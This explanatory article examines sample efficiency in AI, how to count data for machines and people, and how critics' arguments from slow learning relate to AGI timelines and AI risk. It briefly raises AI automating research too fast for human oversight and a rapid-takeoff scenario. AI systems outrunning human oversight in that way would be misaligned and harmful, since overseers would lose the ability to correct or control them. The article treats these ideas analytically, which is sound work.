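# How past dismissals of AI capability based on sample inefficiency have held up

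## What sample efficiency means

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, describes how few samples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A sample is one unit of experience, such as a word, a labelled image, a game, or an action and its result. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, but it also applies to children and monkeys.

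Modern AI systems usually learn from far more data than any person encounters in a lifetime. For years critics took this as a sign that the systems lacked something basic, and many concluded that AI with human-level general intelligence was a long way off. Whether dangerous capabilities were also a long way off is a separate question, because a system might have one without matching people in every area. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks, helping with weapons, or automating AI research that moves too fast for people to oversee.

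### Data, computation and the stages of training

Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, define sample efficiency by the data a system needs to reach any target level of performance one cares to choose. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, writes the same idea as a formula:

sample efficiency = 1 / S

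S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. An algorithm that needs twice as many samples for the same score is half as efficient. One could instead fix the amount of data and compare scores, but Dorner points out that doubling a score may be trivial in one game and very hard in another. Unlike a doubled sample count, a doubled score therefore has no clear meaning.

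Compute efficiency, by contrast, is how little computation a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, regardless of how much data it uses. Improving one kind of efficiency often worsens the other. Dorner notes that larger language models learn more from the same text but use more computation per word. Neither kind of efficiency is a measure of how long training takes. DQN, a program that learned Atari video games in 2015, trained for nine and a half days on 200 million frames of play. MuZero, a 2019 successor, trained on 20 billion frames, a hundred times as many, in twelve hours because it ran on far more hardware.

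Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The first and largest stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text or other data one token at a time (a token is the unit of text the model reads, about three quarters of an English word). Fine-tuning is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights, usually to suit it to a narrower task. With in-context learning, the model does a new task from instructions or examples in the user's prompt, and its weights don't change. Few-shot learning means learning a task from only a handful of examples, whether they are in the prompt or used for fine-tuning.

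Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, making actions that earn reward more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, generated for training.

The last basic term is the prior, which is whatever a learner already knows or assumes before we start counting samples. Botvinick and colleagues give the example of someone with a new smartphone. The owner has used similar devices for years and can guess how this one probably works, so they try a few sensible gestures instead of every possible one. Strong assumptions, if correct, reduce the amount of data a learner needs. A generic neural network starts with very weak assumptions, which is a large part of why it learns slowly.

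### Four quantities under one name

When people say that AI is or is not sample-efficient, they may have any of four quantities in mind.

Sample efficiency can refer to how much data a system needs when it is trained from scratch, starting from random weights. The very large figures are for this kind of training. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, reports that reinforcement learning usually needs millions of samples even for simple tasks.

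Sample efficiency can also refer to how much data a system needs to adapt after it has already trained on something else. The same survey covers methods that pretrain in one domain and then need only a few samples in the target domain, and it describes the gain as indirect. That description seems right, because the system still needed the earlier data, which is counted separately.

Even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for what evolution gave people at birth, a pretrained model may still need far more data than a person to learn a new skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that evolution would not explain why such a model needs worked examples from hundreds of human experts to pick up one more skill, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. He adds that reinforcement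 learning may use hundreds to thousands of rollouts on a single task, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

Sample efficiency can also refer to the number of examples a model needs in its prompt. This number can be very small, sometimes zero, but it is hard to achieve that without a large number of examples in training. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on no more data than a child might hear, limits training data to 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the contest's organisers, describes in-context learning as difficult to instil in models at that scale and calls the problem open.

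The remaining quantity is the number of actions a learner needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. The learner gets no examples, so it has to try actions to find out what they do, and wasted actions count toward the total. Action efficiency compares the number of actions an agent takes to solve such an environment with the number people take the first time they see it. A language model's result depends partly on its harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and prompts.

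A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that learns a notation from two examples in a prompt may have read trillions of tokens beforehand, and may still play badly in a simple game it has never seen. None of the four covers continual learning, which means keeping and building on what is learned after deployment. A model can learn a task from its prompt and retain none of it in the next conversation.

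### The human-machine data ratio

The sample ratio between a machine and a person is the number of samples the machine needs divided by the number the person needs to reach the same performance, counted in the same unit. A ratio of 1 means they need the same number, and a ratio above 1 means the machine needs more.

Suppose a person learns to recognise a rare moth in photographs with 90 per cent accuracy after seeing five labelled pictures.

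| How the machine learns (invented figures) | Machine's samples | Person's samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Fine-tuning after pretraining | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Examples in the prompt | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

The ratio varies by a factor of more than 3,000 across the rows, even though the moth and the person stay the same and the arithmetic in every row is correct. The difference comes from what the machine had already learned. The top row compares a blank network with an adult who has spent decades looking at things, including insects. The bottom row compares that adult with a model that may have seen more photographs than any human ever will. A writer can therefore quote 2,000 to make machines look hopeless, or 0.6 to claim that they have overtaken us.

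The same difficulty arises with animals. Botvinick and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one with food beneath it. He used each pair for six rounds, then replaced it with a new one. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only one try with a new pair to know which object to pick. Whether they learned from one sample or from hundreds depends on whether the earlier pairs are counted.

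A model can also get a prior from a teacher model. The BabyLM competition lets contestants use an outside model to help train their entry, and that teacher may have trained on any amount of text. Any text the teacher generates for the entry counts towards the word limit. If the entry is trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, which carry far more information than plain text, the teacher's own training words count as well. Without these rules, a contestant could draw on a trillion words through the teacher and claim to have used a hundred million.

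The unit matters too. On the Atari benchmark, two hours of play comes to 100,000 agent steps or 400,000 frames, because each chosen action lasts for four frames. Anyone who sets one paper's steps against another's frames is out by a factor of four before the argument begins. Language is worse, since it is unclear what belongs in the human column. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Count everything the person sees and feels as well, and Patel's figure rises to tens or hundreds of billions, which shrinks the ratio at least fiftyfold. (Patel doubts that the extra data does much of the work, since people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent.)

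The performance level also matters because learning curves can cross. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, ran well-known Atari algorithms on a small budget of 100,000 interactions and a large one of 200 million frames, and their ranking differed between the two. A simple network design from 2016 beat several more elaborate ones when data was scarce, although the elaborate kind had performed best when data was plentiful. Korkmaz also proves, for a simplified setting, that a cruder model can do better with little data and worse with a lot. The study compares algorithms with each other rather than with people, but a ratio between human and machine sample efficiency measured at a beginner's level may likewise be a poor guide to the ratio at an expert's level.

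### Whether imagined experience counts

Measuring sample efficiency requires deciding what counts as a sample. This is hard for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go.

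The chess figure covers the whole training run, so it is not the number of games AlphaZero needed to reach any particular standard. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program it was measured against, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or about 19 million games if they were played at an even pace. The figure also excludes the simulations AlphaZero ran before each move, using the exact rules of chess, which it had from the start. It ran 800 per move, so a game of eighty moves included 64,000 simulations but counts as one game.

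Later systems were not given the rules. They learned a world model, which predicts what actions will do in an environment, and then practised inside it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early example called SimPLe. It plays the real game and uses the recordings to train a network that predicts the next frames and rewards. It then improves its play inside that network, returns to the real game for more recordings, and repeats the loop fifteen times. The simulated games are short, typically fifty steps, and each starts from a recorded moment of real play, because the network's errors accumulate over long runs. By the end, SimPLe has taken about 100,000 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one, or 152 simulated steps for every real one.

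*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from recorded play and never interacted with the real game during training, so its count of real actions is zero.

Reinforcement learning researchers conventionally leave imagined steps out of the sample count. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, counts only samples of the environment, and says that learned models reduce the number needed if their predictions are good. The reason for the convention is that real steps can be difficult to collect. Real machinery tends to be slow, fragile or expensive, as *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stresses, and on some systems a single step takes an hour or even months.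 Hafner and colleagues add that letting a half-trained robot act in the world is often unsafe. Mistakes in imagined steps do no physical damage, so a robot's owner has good reason to count only the real ones.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the imagined games should still count when the aim is to understand what kind of learner a system is. He imagines a person who plays chess against a computer for fifteen minutes, long enough to be sure of the rules, and then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing against himself in his head. It would be true but very strange to say that he became good at chess after fifteen minutes with the real game. By the same reasoning, even if AlphaZero turned out to need only a hundred outside games to learn the rules, the roughly 40 million games it played would still be an important fact about it.

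One reply is that people may rehearse too, in dreams or unconsciously, and nobody has counted the games they imagine. Byrnes doubts that much of this happens unconsciously. He adds that people replaying a memory are mostly not attending to anything else, so the human total already includes those hours. This second point seems strong for any comparison based on time, but it is weaker if brains can replay events much faster than they happened, which is disputed.

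Repeated text poses a milder form of the same problem, and the BabyLM organisers have changed how they treat it. In the first contest, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), rereading a passage did not generally count as reading more, so a contestant with enough computers could train on the same 100 million words many times. The 2024 contest showed that entries with more computation tended to do better, and *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) added a second limit on the total words a model reads, including repeats. The limit for the 100-million-word track is a billion words, or about ten passes. Gul and colleagues accept that a child may keep learning from the memory of a sentence, but they consider hundreds of exposures to every sentence implausible. They also count the words a model generates during its own training, contrary to the convention in reinforcement learning.

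*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the corpus, which is the text available for training, from cumulative exposure, which is the text actually presented to the model. The same distinction would be useful for games. For SimPLe, the two numbers would be 100,000 real steps and 15.2 million imagined ones. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot can learn on a factory floor would look at the number of real steps, and someone asking whether the program learns the way a person does would need both numbers.

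## The arguments from slow learning and who made them

At its most reassuring, the argument from slow learning has three premises:

1. AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same things.
2. The gap will persist until someone makes a breakthrough.
3. An AI system cannot be dangerous on a large scale until the gap closes.

The conclusion is that AI is no threat, or won't be one for a long time.

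Few people have put the whole argument in writing. Critics of AI usually asserted the first premise and often the second, but mostly left the third unstated. Even if all three premises are true, they only show that AI won't become dangerous before the breakthrough. Concluding that the breakthrough is a long way off requires a fourth premise about how soon researchers will find a better method, and measurements of today's systems can't establish that premise.

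Three different conclusions are also easy to confuse. The first is that current methods have a ceiling, so no amount of scaling will take them to human-level general intelligence. Someone who believes this can still expect a better method next year. The second is that human-level AI is a long way off, which requires both the ceiling and slow progress towards the methods that come next. The third is that the risk is low. A long timeline doesn't establish that by itself, because a system well short of human-level intelligence might still be very good at breaking into computers.

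Most critics were writing about general intelligence, not danger, so their version of the third premise was that a slow learner can't be generally intelligent. Some make this true by definition. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. That may be a good definition, but we can't use it to determine whether a slow learner could help someone make a weapon.

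### Critics who saw a ceiling

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that people learn from fewer examples than neural networks do and learn something richer from each one, using the Atari game Frostbite as one of their cases. They laid out a research programme for building into machines some of what infants seem to start with, such as an intuitive grasp of objects and of other people's goals. They asserted the first premise and suggested a ceiling for networks that lack these ingredients, but they did not argue that AI is harmless.

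The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, made ten criticisms of the technique, the first being that it was "data hungry". He gave the example of an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person told this definition can say at once whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition like this, and that it worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. In his own experiments, by contrast, seven-month-old babies had learned abstract, language-like rules from two minutes of unlabelled examples.

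Marcus thought networks needed so much data because of an underlying problem, their failure on cases unlike those they had trained on. In 1997 he had trained small networks to repeat back binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks got some new even numbers right but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when given 15. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example had required a final 1. Adding units or layers didn't help, and training on more even numbers presumably wouldn't have either.

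This is an argument for a ceiling, though a soft one. Marcus qualified most of his complaints with "thus far", and he wanted to supplement deep learning rather than abandon it. He allowed that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for anything else. He gave no date for human-level AI. He mentioned danger once, in a parenthesis saying that apocalyptic fears still seemed for now to be science fiction, and he didn't base this on the need for data. His largest fear was that researchers would get stuck on the wrong methods. Marcus was not among the people who thought AI was safe. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he urged the US Senate to regulate the industry.

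The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts, with Jeffrey Watumull, who worked on AI at a technology company, drew a similar contrast in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay of March 2023. They wrote that a language model takes in hundreds of terabytes of data, while a child works out the grammar of a language from very little. But they cared more about what models learn than about how much data it takes. In their view, a model finds correlations instead of looking for explanations as a mind does, and it learns real languages no more easily than ones no human could learn. More data, they thought, wouldn't change that. They thought machines might one day surpass human minds but saw no sign of it yet. They also feared that AI would degrade science and debase ethics.

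*AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page by an academic at Wellesley College, estimates how many words a child hears. A child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million by the age of four, and the author thinks the true number is at least ten times lower. Language models train on billions of words. The author concludes that a system so bad at learning lacks general intelligence, and that getting from language models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, will require fundamental breakthroughs. The author also expects that truly efficient learners, if anyone invents them, won't need giant data centres. The page belongs to a series on the harms and hazards of AI hype, so the author still sees reasons for concern.

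### From slow learning to no urgent danger

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, came much closer to making the whole argument. He has often pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which no AI system could do, and that a cat understands the physical world better than the best language models. He inferred that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence and would have to be replaced by systems that learn a world model from video and other sensory data. In May 2024 he wrote that the field needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before anyone hurried to control AI much smarter than people. That October he told the Wall Street Journal, in coarser language, that talk of an existential threat from AI was nonsense.

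LeCun's argument more or less includes all three premises, but his optimism doesn't rest on them alone. He expects machines to surpass people in every area eventually. He thinks they will be safe even then, because engineers will build in objectives and guardrails that constrain them, and because intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate. If slow learning turned out to have no bearing on danger, he would lose a reason for thinking that work on control can wait, but not his reasons for thinking it will succeed.

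Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives the most explicit recent version of the argument. Bouchard holds that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data, that current systems learn extremely slowly, and that scaling won't fix this. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then, by Bouchard's figures, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compares this with a professional who, on a generous assumption, has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total, and finds that AlphaStar's self-play was still more than 2,500 times as long.

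Could AI companies simply supply 2,500 times as much data? Bouchard gives five reasons why not:

- The electricity doesn't exist. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, Bouchard says that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
- AI can't yet learn from video in the way it learns from text, and more computation won't solve that.
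- For many skills there is hardly any data. Therapists rarely record their sessions, and companies negotiate behind closed doors.
- Many jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt from a few new cases. Bouchard counts AI research among the most changeable jobs of all.
- Language models generalise so weakly that, in trillions of tokens of output, they had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

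The last of these reasons was out of date within a year. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that by November 2026, AI systems had produced hundreds of important mathematical results and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous questions with a million-dollar reward. The other four reasons are about energy, data and adaptation, so the mathematical results don't settle them.

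Bouchard also states a premise that other critics left out, which is that only an AGI could plausibly automate all human labour or take over the world. By Bouchard's definition, an AGI must learn from as little data as a person does. The premise leaves open whether AI short of AGI could cause lesser catastrophes, such as a very large cyberattack. Bouchard's conclusion is about when AGI will arrive, not whether it would be safe. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000.

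That figure is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's remark that we have no idea when someone will solve the video problem. If we have no idea, we can't be 99.9 per cent sure that it won't happen within seven years. Bouchard could answer that several such problems all have to be solved within that time. That lowers the odds, but hardly to one in a thousand if we are equally ignorant about each problem.

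Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who wanted to count AlphaZero's imagined games, pressed Bouchard on this point. He wrote that in 2018 language models were the subject of a paper or two, and almost nobody would have believed that within seven years they would pass PhD exams and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that some other obscure method could advance just as fast. Bouchard replied that seven years of work on language models had brought a lot of progress but not AGI, so the precedent doesn't show that seven years is enough to reach it.

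### The same gap as a reason to worry

Byrnes accepts that current methods learn far less efficiently than the brain and that scaling won't close the gap. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, a 2025 interview, he also said that language models would stall before becoming truly dangerous. In early 2026 he withdrew the idea of a plateau, since chess programs also keep getting better at chess, but he still expected language models to remain permanently worse than the brain in some respects. These views amount to a version of all three premises, yet he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 90 per cent.

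He reaches this conclusion because he disagrees with Bouchard about the missing fourth premise. In his view, the brain is proof that a much better learning algorithm exists, so somebody may find it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes discusses an old scenario in which a small team goes from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough for human-level AI, even to train it from scratch. He bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and only in small part on sample efficiency. The Wellesley academic also expects that efficient learners won't need giant data centres, and seems to regard this as good news. Byrnes thinks it means that the dangerous system could arrive with little warning.

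Byrnes has a better version of LeCun's driving example. He concedes that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with a company's whole stock of driving data, because the teenager also has years of ordinary life to draw on. He therefore imagines a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years wandering through virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learns to drive from 30 hours in a real car. That would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have done, so if anyone had such an algorithm, they would have used it. The resulting system might be too large for a car's computer, which could explain why nobody sells one, but not why nobody has shown one in a laboratory.

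Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also believes in the gap but doesn't find it comforting. On Patel's podcast in November 2025 he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that this was fundamental. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and models are like a more extreme version of the first. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he also agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle. Sutskever nevertheless expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. He expected it to become superhuman after that, and he worries about how powerful such systems would be.

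A participant in the online dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues against confidence that AGI is close, which is a much weaker claim than confidence that it is far away. He thinks current designs may lack what it takes to become a strong mind, and one sign he lists is that they need a large number of samples.

### Hinton's reply

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, used to share the critics' concern. Marcus quotes a 2017 paper in which Hinton and his co-authors warned that standard image-recognition networks might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". For such a network to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, the number of either its internal detectors or its labelled training pictures had to grow exponentially.

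By May 2023 he had changed his mind about whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as having "suddenly switched" his view. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain and now considered AI a fairly imminent existential threat.

Learning speed was part of the reason. In the MIT Technology Review interview that Fortune drew on, Hinton said that people had seemed to have some kind of magic because they learned new skills from so few examples. He thought this argument failed because a large language model that has already been trained learns new tasks extremely quickly. On this view, a fair comparison is between a pretrained model and an educated adult, and the adult's advantage then mostly disappears.

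Hinton was talking about learning after pretraining, and he didn't deny that pretraining takes an enormous amount of text. His reply is strong against Marcus's schmister example, where the person also already knows what sisters and ages are. It is weaker against Byrnes, who also allows for the machine's years of preparation and still finds that it can't learn to drive.

Hinton also argued that GPT-4's learning algorithm might be better than ours, because GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. That comparison concerns how much knowledge fits into a network of a given size. A system could do very well on that measure and still need a million times more data than a person.

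### How Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel has written about this question often, and his conclusions have changed a lot. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he named continual learning as the main bottleneck. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length in a reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel had spent a lot of time trying to get language models to help with his podcast and rated them five out of ten on simple writing tasks. It bothered him that they stayed at five, where a new employee would have improved with practice. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never touched the instrument.

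Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 one could learn on the job as well as a person. He said he had seen no public evidence of models needing less data. He still thought the field was on track for AGI, and he was not arguing that AI was safe. He thought that once models could learn on the job, copies working across the economy could pool their experience and improve explosively.

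The replies that Mowshowitz collected were mostly about timing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that models learn less from each update than people do, but he thought the difference was one of degree and already shrinking. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suspected that the limitation would last until someone found a trick to get around it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programmers to speed up the search for a method.

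In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this effort would be wasted if a human-like learner were close, since such a learner could pick up the skills at work. He also found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would discover the algorithm for AGI.

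Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* followed in June 2026. He compares the 200 million tokens of language a person takes in by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions that companies use to train the leading models, and calls the difference close to a million-fold. The ratio is 50,000 for ten trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion, so his figure is towards the top of his own range. Patel doesn't think evolution can make up the difference by having trained us in advance, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes and the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which leaves no room in our genes for a trained network. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning, and that each of us still does the learning within a lifetime.

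The essay's most technical argument concerns the second premise. Larger models learn more from the same text, and the brain has perhaps twenty times as many connections as a leading model has weights, so it is tempting to think that size will close the gap. Patel answers with the formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their Chinchilla experiments in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

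Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a company divides its computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. If the model were infinitely large, the size term would disappear, and the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss returned to its original value. The company could then cut its data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Even an infinitely large model of the current kind would therefore close only a small part of a million-fold gap, and Patel concludes that people are on a different curve. The formula describes one family of methods, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to find another.

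Patel did not conclude that slow learning would hold AI back commercially. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can make money even if the training is very wasteful. He left open whether AI systems without human-level sample efficiency could solve the research problems that remain before AI can learn as humans do, and promised to return to the question.

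In a follow-up, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argued that sample inefficiency would matter in fields like politics and business, where anyone who wants to get good has to learn from little experience. A thousand copies of an agent can work on the same programming problem at once, each with its own copy of the code, but nobody can rerun an election or a company's first ten years a thousand times.

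On 13 November 2026 Patel announced that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and to match or beat the best experts in every field by 2030. He was persuaded by what models were doing in mathematics. Two years earlier he had asked the head of Anthropic why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries, and he now saw them doing it constantly. He thought AI research resembled the kind of mathematics that models were best at, with well-defined problems and measurable results.

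Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still described models as lacking basic learning capabilities and said that this did limit their usefulness. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He also said that one of the key differences between people and current AI is how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game.

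In December 2025 he inferred that slow learners would not discover how to build a fast one, but by November 2026 he expected them to be good enough at research to do so. This is less of a reversal than it first appears, because the June essay had left the question open. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* likewise grants that today's algorithms need a great deal of data but expects automated researchers to invent better ones.

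### The claims in testable form

| Author | Date | Claim | Testable implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | 2017 | Networks lack built-in ingredients that let people learn from little | Adding such ingredients should sharply cut the data a network needs |
| Marcus | 2018 | Deep learning is data hungry and needs supplementing to reach AGI | Networks alone should fail to apply a new word after one verbal definition |
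| LeCun | 2022–2024 | Language models won't reach human-level AI, and control is not yet urgent | Systems trained mainly on text should stay poor at learning physical skills |
| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull | March 2023 | Models find correlations and don't learn as children do | Models should learn impossible languages as easily as real ones |
| Hinton | May 2023 | Pretrained models learn new tasks very quickly | On a new task, a pretrained model should need about as few examples as an adult |
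| Patel | June 2025 | Continual learning is the main bottleneck | Even odds that by 2032 AI learns on the job as well as a person |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | A far more efficient algorithm awaits discovery | Someone should be able to train human-level AI on modest hardware |
| Bouchard | November 2025 | Scaling can't make up for slow learning | No AGI before the end of 2032 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Models generalise much worse than people | Models should stumble on tasks close to those they have practised heavily |
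| Patel | June 2026 | Larger models can't close a gap of nearly a million-fold | Size alone should cut data needs by no more than about ten times |
| Patel | November 2026 | Automated research will lead to superintelligence despite slow learning | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 |

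## How large the gap with humans is

The first premise is that AI systems need far more data than people to learn the same things. Critics most often quote figures from language, where we can roughly count how much data both people and AI systems learn from.

### Words heard and tokens read

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and a little over 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years could reach 400 million. A child in a home where people talk much less may hear only about 6 million words by five and 30 million by twenty.

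At those rates, a 12-year-old has heard between 14 and 144 million words. A round number for a child of 12 or 13 is 100 million. Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour to get his figure of 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, by adulthood.

Recordings from real homes fit these limits. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, put cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day during each child's first 1,000 days. The transcripts for the eight children they have analysed contain 6 to 27 million words each, or roughly 190,000 to 850,000 words a month if each recording lasted the median 960 days.

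Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, some of which were images. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. All four are open models from 2024 and 2025, and many developers of closed models keep their figures secret. At three quarters of a word per token, 15 to 40 trillion tokens is about 11 to 30 trillion words.

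| Person | Words of language | Ratio to 15 trillion tokens | Ratio to 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 5, hears little speech | 6 million | 1.9 million | 5 million |
| Aged 5, hears a lot | 60 million | 190,000 | 500,000 |
| Aged 12 or 13 | 100 million | 110,000 | 300,000 |
| Aged 20, hears little speech | 30 million | 380,000 | 1 million |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 150 million | 75,000 | 200,000 |
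| Aged 20, reads a lot | 400 million | 28,000 | 75,000 |

These ratios don't hold performance constant. A model that has read 15 trillion tokens can write software, answer legal questions and translate between dozens of languages, and no 12-year-old can do all that. To compare their data needs fairly, we would have to know how much text a model needs before it can use language as well as the child does.

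Nobody has a good common test for measuring the gap. Frank points out that researchers often set language models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with a lot of help. He thinks this mismatch may account for much of the apparent difference. Some gap would probably remain even with better tests, he thinks, because adults pass most of the tests used on language models after seeing a tiny fraction of the text. He put the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, based on the models of the day, including GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 500 billion tokens.

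The same comparison appeared in the news again in August 2026, in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The article summarises an MIT Technology Review feature based on interviews with experts and reports no new experiment. Frank, one of the experts, said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would be a "nonsense generator" after 30 million.

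The new experiment of 2026, by Raviv and colleagues, points partly the other way. They trained a separate model for each of the eight children, starting from random weights, on the speech around that child in the order the child heard it. One part of the model learned to divide the sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. Whenever a sequence of units became reliably predictable, the model stored it in a dictionary as a word or phrase. At the end of each simulated day, the model also went back over some speech from earlier days, imitating what the brain is thought to do during sleep. The models acquired thousands of words, at close to the children's pace.

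Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, according to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a Russian news report on the version published in Science. Models without the replay performed poorly even when they received plenty of speech each day.

But "learning a word" meant something different for the models and the children. The children's scores came from parents, who reported which words their child understood or said. A model got credit for recognizing a familiar sequence of sounds, even if it hadn't learned what the sequence meant. Three settings, including the amount of replay, also varied from child to child, so the close match in pace is partly due to fitting. And the models heard clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts, without household noise. The experiment is good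 evidence that a child's surroundings contain enough regularity for a learner with no built-in knowledge of language to pick out words. Learning to hold a conversation from the same recordings would be much harder.

### Counting what the senses take in

Children do more than listen to words, and several people have objected that a fair count should include everything they see and feel. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, LeCun estimated how much data reaches a four-year-old's brain through the eyes:

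2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes

He compared this with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion bytes. By that count, the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the model.

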